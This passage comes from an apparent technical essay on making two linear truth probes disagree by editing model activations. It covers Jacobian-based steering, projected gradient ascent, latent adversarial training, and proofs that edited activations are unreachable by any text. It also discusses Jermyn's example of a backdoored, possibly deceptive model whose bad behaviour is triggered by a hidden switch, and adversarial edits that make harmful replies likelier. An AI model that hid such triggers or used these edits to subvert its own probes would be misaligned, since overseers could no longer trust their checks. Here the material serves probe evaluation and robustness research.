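The correlation ρ has to come from data, but it also predicts how probes behave on text. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the earlier finding to three models and 24 datasets about truth, gender and general language tasks. The correlation between a probe and one trained on the test task predicted transfer with an R² above 0.93 in every setting, while the R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. They also checked whether the scores within each class follow a bell curve. Most were close, with 73% of the skewness values (a measure of lopsidedness) within 0.5 of zero and 79% of the kurtosis values (a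 measure of tail heaviness) within 1. Most of the heavy tails came from the sycophancy data, where extreme scores are more common than a bell curve implies.

True and false statements form two clusters, but this changes the estimate little as long as both probes separate the clusters equally well. Truth moves both scores together, so a large gap between true and false statements doesn't bring the split closer. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 1 within a cluster, the cluster means are at +3 and −3 for both probes, and the correlation within a cluster is only 0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.95. The split that lies 12.6 standard deviations from the overall mean lies 13.1 from the nearer cluster's mean, measured by the variation within that cluster.

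### Editing an earlier layer

The model's own computation enters once the search edits one layer and the probes read a later one. Suppose the edit is at layer 10 and the probes read layer 20. For a small edit δ, the layer-20 activation changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each number at layer 20 changes with each number at layer 10. A probe with weights u then changes its score by

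u·(Jδ) = (Jᵀu)·δ

The vector q = Jᵀu is in effect the same probe moved back to layer 10. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use this step to design steering vectors. For one probe, the shortest edit that changes the score by k is (k/‖q‖²)q. For two, the shortest edit that changes A's score by k and leaves B's alone has length

k/(‖q_A‖√(1 − c_q²))

where c_q is the cosine similarity between q_A and q_B. The expression has the same form as before, but J now determines both the cosine and the length of q_A.

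Suppose that, in the example with x and y, the layers between 10 and 20 pass x on unchanged but shrink y to a hundredth of its size. Probes A and B are still perpendicular at layer 20, but q_A and q_B are almost parallel at layer 10. The shortest edit at layer 10 that changes A's score by 4 without changing B's is then about 283 units long instead of 4. If the layers erased y completely, no small edit at layer 10 would separate the probes, so we can learn something about the model from a failed search in this setting.

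*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed exact Jacobians for four language models, from the middle block of layers to the last block and from one token to the next. The singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions, fell off approximately as a power law, so changes in a few directions are passed on far more strongly than changes in most others. How easy it is to separate two truth probes from an earlier layer depends on whether the difference between them lies along one of these strong directions.

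Editing an earlier layer doesn't guarantee that the model contributes to the disagreement, though. The residual stream is a running total, so a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless later layers cancel it. If those layers hardly respond to the edit, J is close to the identity matrix, and the search finds the same geometric split as before. One check is to subtract δ from the edited layer-20 activation and run the probes again. If they still disagree, the model's response to the edit was enough to separate them. Another option is to edit only earlier tokens while the probes read the last one. Each token has its own running total, so the edits can affect the last token only through attention.

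Wang and colleagues also argue that length is the wrong measure of an edit at an intermediate layer. They measure how much the edit changes the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, and derive the edit that changes one probe's score by a given amount while changing those probabilities the least. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) similarly aims to move a probe's score to a target while preserving unrelated predictions. In tests on verb forms, such as turning "run" into "runs", a version of FishBack that minimised plain length disturbed unrelated words more than FishBack itself did, by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B.

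Changing an activation in a direction that doesn't affect the next token adds nothing to this measure, so a search that minimises it would favour probe disagreements that don't affect what the model writes. These may be useful for showing that a probe detects something the model doesn't use, but an activation that scores low could still be very far from any natural one.

The Jacobian describes only small edits, since J changes as the activation moves. FishBack takes several steps and recomputes J along the way, although on the larger models it holds J fixed to save compute. Some evidence suggests that the linear approximation remains useful for larger edits. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* takes steering vectors directly from the directions that a Jacobian stretches most. By one measure, these vectors performed about as well as vectors from a full gradient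 search between the same layers, with a fraction of the compute. The full search did slightly better when a language model judged the steered model's text.

### Projected gradient ascent

When the layers in between bend the relationship too much for a formula, the standard method is projected gradient ascent. It looks for the best edit whose length is at most some limit ε. With m for the split margin defined earlier, h for the original activation and f for the layers between the edit and the probes, the problem is to maximise m(f(h + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The search proceeds as follows:

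1. Start with a small random δ, add it to the activation and run the remaining layers up to the probes.
2. Compute the margin and work backwards through those layers to find its gradient g with respect to δ.
3. Take a step uphill, replacing δ with δ + ηg/‖g‖, where η is the step size.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction (the projection), and repeat.

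*FreeLB* (2019) applies almost the same procedure to the vectors that represent words at a language model's input. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through part of the model. The search doesn't need the batch of trial texts that a token search runs at every step, because its steps can be any size, and a small enough step in the direction of the gradient increases the margin.

If the probes read the edited layer itself, there are no local optima either. The margin is the smaller of two linear functions, so it has no separate peaks, and the allowed edits form a solid ball. From a starting point where both scores are zero, the largest margin within the ball is

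ε√((1 − c)/2)

which is 0.71ε for perpendicular probes and 0.22ε at c = 0.9. Doubling the limit doubles the margin. Whoever chooses ε therefore also chooses how strongly the probes will disagree. With several layers in between, the problem can have local optima again, and the search needs restarts, as it does with tokens.

The same loop is part of latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even under harmful edits to its activations. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes this training as alternating between two loops. The inner loop holds the model fixed and optimises the edit to cause bad behaviour. The outer loop holds the edit fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. A search for disagreement between truth probes needs only the inner loop, with the split margin as the objective instead of bad behaviour.

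Researchers who use the inner loop have had to choose which layers and tokens it may edit. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) edited four layers spread evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the length of the edit at each layer, and found that this typically worked better than editing one layer. Their edits make a harmful reply more probable and a harmless one less probable. They edited only the prompt tokens, so the edits could affect the reply only through attention. The same arrangement would be possible with truth probes that read the last token of a statement.

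In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues tried to keep their edits realistic by clipping the edited activations to the minimum and maximum values in the current batch, so that the search would stay out of irrelevant parts of the space. They also tried measuring the edit relative to each coordinate's usual spread, but this made no clear difference.

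Neither precaution deals with correlations. If two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, each will typically range from about −3 to 3 in a batch of a thousand texts. Clipping therefore allows the point (2, −2), even though it lies 12.6 standard deviations from the mean in that direction. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's results suggest that this matters in practice. When they ignored correlations and kept only each coordinate's spread, the R² for predicting transfer between truth probes fell from 0.98 to 0.44. On general language tasks, it fell from 0.94 to almost zero. Truth probes often differ in combinations of coordinates that vary little in ordinary text, so clipping each coordinate to its observed range still allows most of the disagreements.

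The limit ε also needs a sensible value. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a search for vectors of a fixed length that, when added at an early layer, change a later layer as much as possible. For most prompts, vectors of an intermediate length gave fluent replies that differed from the original, while shorter ones had no meaningful effect and longer ones produced gibberish. Random vectors of that intermediate length mostly reworded the original reply, if they changed it at all. The post's explanation is that the model damps random noise, so a vector with a large effect must lie along a direction that the model uses.

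Comparing against a random edit would be less informative for probe scores. A random edit of length 4 in 2,880 dimensions typically moves a probe's score by only about 0.07, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. An optimised edit would move the score much more even if the model did no computation. A better control is to search for splits between pairs of random probes, with the same layers and the same limit. If random probes can be split just as easily, the result isn't specific to truth probes.

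### The case for editing states

The best reason to search activations anyway is that some texts are practically impossible to find. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, imagines a model that behaves well unless its input contains a valid solution to a hard cryptographic problem, such as the two prime factors of a very large number. Multiplying the factors to check them is easy, but finding them may be infeasible. No search over inputs will trigger the bad behaviour unless it solves the problem. However, Jermyn argues that something inside the model must record whether the check succeeded, and an adversary who can edit activations only needs to find that record and change it.

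This example also shows that a state can be reachable even when nobody can write a text that produces it. The factors exist, so some text does produce the state with the switch on.

Similarly, suppose the model prepares a false answer whenever the switch is on. Truth probe A reads whether a statement is true, and truth probe B reads the answer the model is about to give. The probes agree on every text that anyone can produce, because none of those texts turns the switch on. Turning it on directly at an early layer would make the probes disagree, because B would follow the false answer while A continued to follow the truth.

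However, a search that edits the probes' own layer would find a split whether or not the model had a switch, because it would use the formula from the start of this section to change the two scores directly. Jermyn's argument therefore supports activation search only when the edit has to act through the model's computation. His proposal meets this condition because the adversary succeeds only if the model's output becomes bad, and some layers always lie between the edit and the output.

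Jermyn saw that too much freedom would make the search trivial. If the aim is to stop a model from ever writing the word "kill", an adversary can always win by pushing the final layer's activations towards that word. He therefore proposes three limits:

- **Layer:** the adversary may not touch the last few layers.
- **Sparsity:** it may change only a small share of the activations in a layer, for example 10%.
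- **Size:** it may add 5 to an activation, say, but not an enormous number.

He adds that excessive freedom is easy to recognise, because the adversary then always wins.

By that standard, a search at the probes' own layer has too much freedom, and limits on sparsity and size hardly help. A search that can change only 288 of 2,880 coordinates can still make two probes disagree, unless their weights are parallel on those coordinates. If the 288 are chosen at random, the shortest edit that works is about three times as long as when every coordinate can change. If the search can choose the coordinates, two are usually enough. A size limit reduces the margin of disagreement but doesn't prevent disagreement when the starting activation is close to both probes' boundaries. Only the limit on layers makes the result depend on the model's computation.

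Jermyn also notes that the approach could fail if a model carries out its calculations in something like encrypted form, so that no simple edit controls what it does later. He thinks this is unlikely for models that are not actively deceptive, and hopes to find the switch early in training, before a deceptive model has had the chance to hide it. Similarly, a search for disagreements between truth probes could miss a difference that the model stores in a tangled form at the layer the search can edit, and still find many unrelated disagreements.

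In a comment on the post, Zeyu Qin argues that selectively modifying the inner state is no easier than finding adversarial inputs. Reaching a numerical target by changing activations is easy, as the formulas show. It is much harder to change one meaningful variable, such as the switch, and leave everything else as some text would have set it. Optimisation doesn't favour that edit if another combination of changes yields a larger margin, and that other combination may even trigger computation that no ordinary text triggers.

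### How much control activations give

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) compares the two kinds of search. Fort gave small language models a context of random tokens and tried to make them continue it with another random sequence. In one version, he optimised the activations of the first few tokens, directly after the embedding layer, for 300 gradient steps. In the other, he replaced the first few tokens, trying every vocabulary item at each position in turn and keeping the best.

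The number of output tokens he could dictate grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations he controlled:

t_max = κa

Here a is the number of controlled tokens, t_max is the length of continuation at which the success rate falls to 50%, and κ is a constant that depends on the model. κ was 24 for Pythia-70M and over 100 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the same family, so one token's activations in the larger model determined more than a hundred tokens of output. In one demonstration, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's activations made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it recite 40 tokens of a poem.

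Replacing tokens gave far less control than changing activations. On Pythia-70M, Fort had to replace about 12 tokens to force one particular output token and about 33 to force four. The table compares the two kinds of attack on that model.

| | Editing activations | Replacing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens determined per controlled token | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Bits the attacker controls per token | 8,192 | about 16 |
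| Input bits needed per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

Per token, activations are about 200 times as powerful, mostly because they contain more bits. An activation in this model consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, while choosing one of about 50,000 tokens takes roughly 16 bits. Per bit, however, tokens are 2.6 times as efficient, which Fort attributes to the model being trained on tokens rather than arbitrary vectors. Activation search therefore seems to be more powerful because it can adjust more values, not because it has special access to what the model represents.

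The gap per token is probably somewhat overstated. Choosing tokens one position at a time can miss tokens that work only in combination, so a better search might need fewer tokens. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the gradient search did not penalise large edits.

Making two truth probes disagree takes much less control than dictating text. If the scores have a correlation of 0.95 and follow the bell curve described earlier, the probes disagree on about 10% of ordinary texts, so a bare disagreement corresponds to only about 3 bits of output. At Fort's rate for tokens, that would require control of fewer than two tokens. A decisive disagreement, with the scores two standard deviations out on opposite sides, corresponds to at least 115 bits, or about 60 tokens. Neither the bell curve nor Fort's rate is reliable that far out, but the contrast is plausible.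 Either search should be able to find weak disagreements. For closely correlated probes, however, there may be no text of reasonable length that produces the large margins an activation search reports.

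## Can any text produce the activation that was found?

An activation search returns a list of numbers that almost certainly no text makes the model produce exactly. But a text can make two truth probes disagree without producing those exact numbers, because each probe's answer depends on only one number computed from the activation. The text's activation can even be far from the one the search found.

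### Different texts give different activations

As before, F(x) is the activation that the unedited model produces for a text x. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if every possible output has at least one input. Whether any text produces a found activation is a question about surjectivity, but the proofs start from injectivity.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that F is almost surely injective, meaning that different texts give different activations at the last token with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. This isn't obvious, because some steps inside a model discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales every vector to a standard size. The theorem covers the usual kind of language model, in which each token can draw only on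 earlier ones, provided that its components are smooth and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.

The proof relies on a property of real-analytic functions, such as sine and the exponential, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Such a function can be zero at scattered points, but if it is zero along an interval, however short, it is zero everywhere. With more variables, the zeros can form curves or surfaces, but they can't fill a region with volume unless the function is zero everywhere.

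Take two different texts s and s′, and let θ stand for all the model's weights. Define

h(θ) = ‖F_θ(s) − F_θ(s′)‖²

Two texts collide when they produce the same activation, so that the squared distance between their activations is zero. Every component of the model is real-analytic in the weights, so this squared distance is too. It is therefore either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. We can rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights where the texts don't collide. If the texts end in different tokens, the layers can do nothing, so that the last activation is just the vector for the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. Random starting weights therefore make the two texts collide with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of texts,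 so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't push the weights into a collision, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without volume. Someone would have to create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two vocabulary items identical vectors.

The researchers also looked for collisions in practice. They took 100,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token activations of all roughly five billion pairs. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.129 apart.

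### From activations back to text

If an activation has a matching text at all, injectivity implies that it has only one. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a text from the activations at every position in one layer. It works through the positions in order:

1. Run the model on each vocabulary item by itself and find the one that gives the first activation.
2. Keep that token, add each vocabulary item after it in turn, and find the one that gives the second activation.
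3. Continue in this way to the last position.

This works because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Recovering 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 2.56 million trials, even though there are about 10¹⁰² possible texts of that length. In practice, SipIt needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens without an error, taking 28 seconds each on average. Ten of the texts were random strings. SipIt also tolerates noise if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

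The same procedure can test an activation found by a search. Suppose the search changed only the last token's activation in a 20-token statement. The first 19 activations determine the first 19 tokens, so only the last token is unknown. Running the model once with each vocabulary item in the last position shows whether any text produces all 20 activations.

However, a probe that reads the last token uses only the last vector in the row, and a completely different text, perhaps of a different length, might produce that vector. Finding such a text is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave designing an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

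### Steered activations almost surely have no text

Mishra and colleagues extended the injectivity proof to activations changed by a steering vector v, which is a fixed vector that someone adds to the model's activations to change its behaviour. For a single edited position, they define

g(θ, v) = ‖F_θ(s′) − (F_θ(s) + v)‖²

The function g is zero when the steered activation of the text s equals the ordinary activation of another text s′. It is real-analytic in θ and v together. When v = 0 it reduces to h, which isn't zero everywhere, so g isn't either. A randomly drawn v therefore has probability zero of producing a match.

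A counting argument leads to the same result. Text can produce only a finite set of activations, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them.

Unlike a random vector, a real steering vector is usually the average activation of one set of texts minus the average of another, so it depends on the same weights as the activations that texts produce. Mishra and colleagues proved that adding it still almost surely gives an activation that no text produces, under the realistic assumption that the texts in each set don't all have the same length or share a token at the same position. They also considered a vector chosen to turn one text's activation into another's. It does so at the chosen token, but if it is also added at the next token, the activation there is almost surely one that no text produces.

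These theorems don't cover edits designed to make truth probes disagree. Such an edit depends on the model's weights through the probes, so the proof for random vectors doesn't directly apply. This gap hardly matters, because adding a tiny random vector to the found activation makes it almost surely unreachable by any text, and if the vector is small enough, neither probe's answer changes.

### Looking for the nearest text

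Mishra and colleagues also tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using two kinds of steering vector and ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered all the prompts from the ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and every model.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the steering vector was also present at the first position, where the activation depends on just one token. Without steering, that activation can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and a steered activation is very unlikely to equal one of them. The result doesn't show whether a long text could produce something close to the steered activation at a later position.

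The researchers then took the nearest vocabulary item at each position, even though it was not a match. To their surprise, the result was usually the original prompt with at most a few tokens changed, even with stronger steering. The model responded to the recovered prompt as it would without steering.

A short calculation helps to explain this. Let r be the activation of the original token and r′ that of a rival. After someone adds v to r, the rival is the closer of the two only if

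2v·(r′ − r) > ‖r′ − r‖²

The rival must lie far enough in the direction of v to make up for its distance from r. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most differences between tokens are almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the left side is usually small. Steering therefore moves the activation away from all the tokens at once, and the original token remains the nearest.

The same would often happen in a search for splits. The text nearest to a found activation may be the statement the search started from, on which the probes agree.

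In a further test with longer texts, the researchers put between 1 and 64 examples of the steered behaviour before each prompt, hoping to move the ordinary activations closer to the steered ones. With enough examples, the Llama model often behaved as if it had been steered. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as the number of examples grew. On the other two models, the distance grew only slightly. In another check, the Llama model copied the steered output word for word, but its activations still didn't match. So a text can reproduce a steered behaviour without reproducing the internal state that steering creates.

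Mishra and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out some other text that comes closer.

### What an exact mismatch leaves open

The theorems apply to any nonzero steering vector. Even adding a vector of length 10⁻³⁰ would almost surely make an activation unreachable, though the activation would be practically unchanged. We therefore can't judge how strange an activation is from the fact that it is unreachable. Its distance from the nearest reachable activation would be more useful to know, but Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work.

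The proofs also treat activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. An edit of length 10⁻³⁰ disappears in the rounding, and the result is reachable after all. Rounding could also make two texts collide. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out when this is impossible. Suppose the activations of a set of texts are all at least a distance D apart, and rounding moves each of their d coordinates to the nearest multiple of δ. No two of them can collide if

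δ < D/√d

Rounding each number to the nearest multiple of δ moves a d-dimensional activation by at most √d·δ/2, so two activations at least D apart stay distinct if this is less than D/2. In tests on 100,000 texts with Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions (different texts producing the same activation) at the models' usual precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits there were a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

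Rounding is unlikely to make an activation with a larger edit match one that a text produces. An activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so it has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible bit patterns. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 2³⁴⁰ texts of 20 tokens. Those texts can therefore produce at most about one in 2³²⁴⁰⁰ of the patterns. Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a Llama model with 4-bit rounding, and the steered activations still had no match.

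The same count limits how close the nearest text can be. Spread over 2,048 dimensions, 340 bits is a sixth of a bit per dimension, which isn't even enough to choose whether each coordinate is positive or negative. Information theory gives a more precise limit. If the target activations follow a round bell curve in k dimensions, and there are 2ᵇ points available to approximate them, then the average squared distance to the nearest point is at least

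2^(−2b/k)

times the average squared distance to the centre of the curve. With b = 340 and k = 2,048, this is 79%. Even if the 20-token texts were placed as well as possible, the nearest would typically be 89% as far from the target as the centre is.

Natural activations vary mostly along far fewer than 2,048 dimensions, which makes the problem easier. With k = 200, more than the number of effective dimensions in Ying and colleagues' data, the limit falls from 89% to 31%. Longer texts also help, since each extra token adds about 17 bits. By this count, texts of about 400 tokens could get within 10% in all 2,048 dimensions.

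These figures are best cases, because the model determines where each text's activation falls. If no text moves the activations in some direction, allowing longer texts won't help. A search for text that reproduces a whole activation will therefore usually find only a rough match, especially if the activation is unusual in many directions.

### A rough match can be enough

A rough match works well for some purposes. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) looked for texts that imitate a steering vector. In one set of experiments, the vector made Gemma-2-2B answer English prompts in German. Akar calculated it from German questions and answers and their English counterparts, at four of the model's 26 layers.

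The vector was added at the template tokens, which are the fixed tokens that a chat model's software inserts between the user's message and the reply. Akar recorded the resulting activations as a target. The next step was to remove the vector and search for 20 tokens to put after the prompt, using the gradient-guided swaps described earlier. The search minimised

Σ ‖a(x) − t‖²

where a(x) is an activation with the extra tokens in place, t is its target, and the sum runs over the four layers and all the template tokens.

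Adding the vector directly gave German answers to 27 of 30 prompts (90%). The extra tokens, which Akar optimised separately for each prompt, gave German answers to 26 (86.7%). On three other models, the tokens worked for 96.7% to 100% of prompts.

The activations didn't become equal, though. In a run that optimised one suffix for 20 prompts together, the distance to the target fell quickly at first but changed little after about 100 of the 250 steps. Separate runs for single prompts followed the same pattern. Akar's results are compatible with the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, which rules out an exact match, because the German answers didn't require one.

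It is less clear how much of the behaviour came from the match. A request to answer in German is easy to put into words, and the model can attend directly to the added tokens while it writes its reply. Akar also ran the procedure backwards, measuring how each suffix changed the activations at the template tokens and then adding that change without the suffix. This gave German answers to only 50% of prompts, or 66.7% when Akar used the average change across all prompts. So part of the suffix's effect probably doesn't pass through the activations that Akar matched. But the comparison isn't exact, because a change added at one layer carries forward to the next, where the procedure adds another.

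Matching activations at more tokens was harder. Akar also tried putting the optimised tokens before the prompt, where they can affect the prompt's activations. In this setup, 60% of the answers were in German when only the template tokens had to match their targets. The figure fell to 33.3% when Akar also added the vector at the prompt tokens and tried to match those activations.

One can also start from the text and look for an edit to the activations that has a similar effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) fits steering methods to reproduce the activations caused by a written instruction. Methods that add a vector at every layer ended up with quite different vectors, even in layers where the resulting activations closely resembled the instruction's. The edit itself is therefore a poor guide to whether the model ends up near a state that text can produce, so one has to compare the activations.

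### Soft tokens and real tokens

Akar also replaced the 20 real tokens with freely optimised soft tokens. At half the steering strength, the model answered 96.7% of prompts in German with soft tokens and 53.3% with real tokens. The weaker target leaves less room for error, which may be why the rough match from real tokens was no longer enough. Some of the gap may also be due to the search itself. The success rate for real tokens rose to 70% when Akar ran the model at higher numerical precision, although this was within the usual variation between runs.

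The success of soft tokens says little about reachability, because with enough of them one can reach almost anything. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved this in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. Each part of a modern transformer layer normalises its input x, computes something from the result, and adds this to x:

y = x + f(N(x))

The normalised vector N(x) has a limited length, so f(N(x)) can never be longer than some number M. Now choose any output y. An input that produces it has to satisfy

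x = y − f(N(x))

The right-hand side always has norm at most ‖y‖ + M, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, which here is the required x. Repeating the argument backwards through the layers gives input vectors that produce the chosen activation exactly. The argument also works for a whole sequence, so one can choose the activations at all positions at once.

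Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer spell out a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which GPT-2 cannot have seen in training. They stress that their theorem assumes free control of the input vectors and doesn't apply to real tokens. In Akar's experiment, the prompt and template tokens were fixed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a perfect match there either. But if a search can choose the input vectors at every position, finding soft tokens that produce a split is no evidence that any text would produce it.

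Turning soft tokens into words afterwards doesn't solve the problem. When Akar replaced each soft token with the most similar vocabulary item, the resulting text produced no German answers.

By contrast, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) had considerable success with a similar step in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They recovered texts from GPT-2's last-layer activations by optimising one soft token at a time. After optimising each one, they ran the model on nearby vocabulary items and kept the first that reproduced the activation. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts completely, or 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and up to 10,000 nearby items instead of 2,000.

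The main difference is probably that Słowikowski and Majewski targeted activations that a real text had produced. A perfectly matching token therefore existed at each position, and the soft token usually ended up near it. Akar's target came from a steering vector, so matching tokens may not have existed. Słowikowski and Majewski also tested candidate tokens in the model, while Akar replaced all 20 tokens at once with the most similar words, without checking each word's effect.

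Their method also makes a real match easy to recognise. When all the tokens were right, the accumulated error stayed around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token it jumped, and by the end of the text it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. A row of activations from an activation search would almost certainly show a similarly large error from the first edited position onwards.

### Pulling an activation back towards natural ones

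If the activation that was found is very unusual, much of the effort in searching for matching text will go toward details that no text can reproduce. Moving the activation closer to natural ones before the search might help.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable tool in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained diffusion models on one billion activations from a middle layer of Llama models processing web pages. A diffusion model learns what typical examples look like by learning to remove noise from them. Unlike the covariance matrix used earlier, it can also capture clusters and curved shapes in the data.

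To correct an edited activation, Luo and colleagues first rescale its coordinates so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on natural text. They then mix the result z with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

They use t = 0.5 and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 small steps. The noise hides part of the activation, and the diffusion model replaces that part with something typical. A larger t corrects more but preserves less of the edit.

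Luo and colleagues applied this to steered activations in Llama 8B. At the same strength of the steered concept, the corrected activations produced more fluent text. The correction also slightly changes activations that were already natural. Running these through the procedure raised the model's average prediction error by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder.

One could treat a found split in the same way and check whether the probes still disagree afterwards. Often they may not. Suppose natural activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in some direction, after the rescaling. With t = 0.5, the procedure then keeps on average a fraction

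σ/√(σ² + 1)

of any displacement in that direction. This is 71% for σ = 1 but only 10% for σ = 0.1. The correction would therefore remove most of a split that depends on one of the low-variation directions in which truth probes often differ. If the probes still disagree after several tries with different noise, the split doesn't depend only on unnatural details, and the corrected activation is a better target for a text search.

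The corrected activation still comes from a continuous range, so almost surely no text can produce it exactly. It may not even be close to an activation that text can produce. Luo and colleagues' model handles each token's activation separately and at one layer, so its output doesn't show whether any sequence of earlier tokens could lead to that activation. The model also matches natural activations imperfectly. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best version for Llama 1B scored 0.53 against real activations, while two samples of real activations scored 0.22 against each other.

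### Reaching two scores instead of a point

So far the target has been the whole activation, but two truth probes use only two numbers computed from it. Suppose the activations in the bats example had a third coordinate for word count, in addition to those for truth and popular belief. An activation search might return (−1.5, 1.2, 7.3). No text produces this, because no text has 7.3 words. But "Bats are blind" produces (−1.5, 1.2, 3), and each probe gives this the same score it gave the activation from the search, so text can produce the same disagreement without producing the same activation.

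A text's activation can therefore differ from the one found in everything that doesn't affect the two scores. The scores can differ too, as long as they are on opposite sides of zero, and the activations that meet this condition fill a whole region. The theorems about steering show only that a finite set of points almost surely misses a given point, so they don't rule out that one of the points falls in this region.

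A text search for splits should therefore not aim for the found activation. Let h* be that activation and m(h*) its margin, the score of the less decisive probe. With weight vectors of length 1, neither score can differ between two activations by more than the distance between them. If a text satisfies

‖F(x) − h*‖ < m(h*)

then it is certain to be a split. But this condition is much stricter than necessary, and a search that minimises the distance can easily end up in the wrong place. For example, the search may have found h* by moving 4 units from a statement on which the probes agree. Another statement, on which they disagree, may be 40 units away. Minimising the distance favours the first statement, which is useless. This is what Mishra and colleagues' test led to when the nearest tokens spelled out the original prompt.

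If a particular pair of scores (a, b) is of interest, the search can minimise

(s_A(F(x)) − a)² + (s_B(F(x)) − b)²

and ignore everything else. If any split will do, it can maximise the margin m(F(x)), as in the input search described earlier. That objective doesn't refer to the found activation at all. The activation search can still suggest which probe is likely to say "true", or which statement to start from, but the text search has to do most of the work.

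Making closely correlated probes disagree decisively also requires much less control than producing a complete activation. The earlier estimate was at least 115 bits, compared with 32,768 for a complete activation. In principle, seven tokens offer enough choices to supply 115 bits, but a search at Fort's rate would need many more tokens.

Still, having enough texts doesn't guarantee that the probes disagree on any of them. Suppose a model always writes the same number into two coordinates, and each probe reads a different one. An activation search can make the probes disagree by giving the coordinates opposite signs, but no text can produce that activation, so the probes agree on every text.

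We can't use the theorems to tell this case from the example with bats, because the activation found is almost surely unreachable in both. Finding a text on which the probes disagree would settle the question. A text search can fail even when such a text exists, so ruling one out would require showing from the model's computation that the two scores always have the same sign.

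## What does a model compute from a state that no text produces?

A model's later layers apply the same weights to an edited activation as to a natural one, but training shaped those weights only on activations that text produces. An activation that no text produces can therefore switch on a hidden pathway, which is computation that ordinary text never triggers. The model may then give the answer the researcher expected for a reason unrelated to how it normally works. If later layers instead ignore the unnatural part of the edit, the model's answer stays the same.

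This question matters when the two truth probes read a later layer than the one the search edits, because otherwise the model computes nothing between the edit and the probes.

### Edits that later layers ignore

Many standard methods for studying models produce unnatural activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines three of them: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of the activation between two texts. In all three cases, the resulting activations differed from natural ones more than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

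Even an edit that combines only natural values can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.4r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that rule this out are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

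Leaving the natural distribution can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, the null space of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector makes no difference, because

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Null spaces can be large. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes each token position separately. It computes 3,072 numbers and then uses a matrix to reduce them to 768. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activations therefore have no effect on anything later. In contrast, they found that every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 affects at least one later component.

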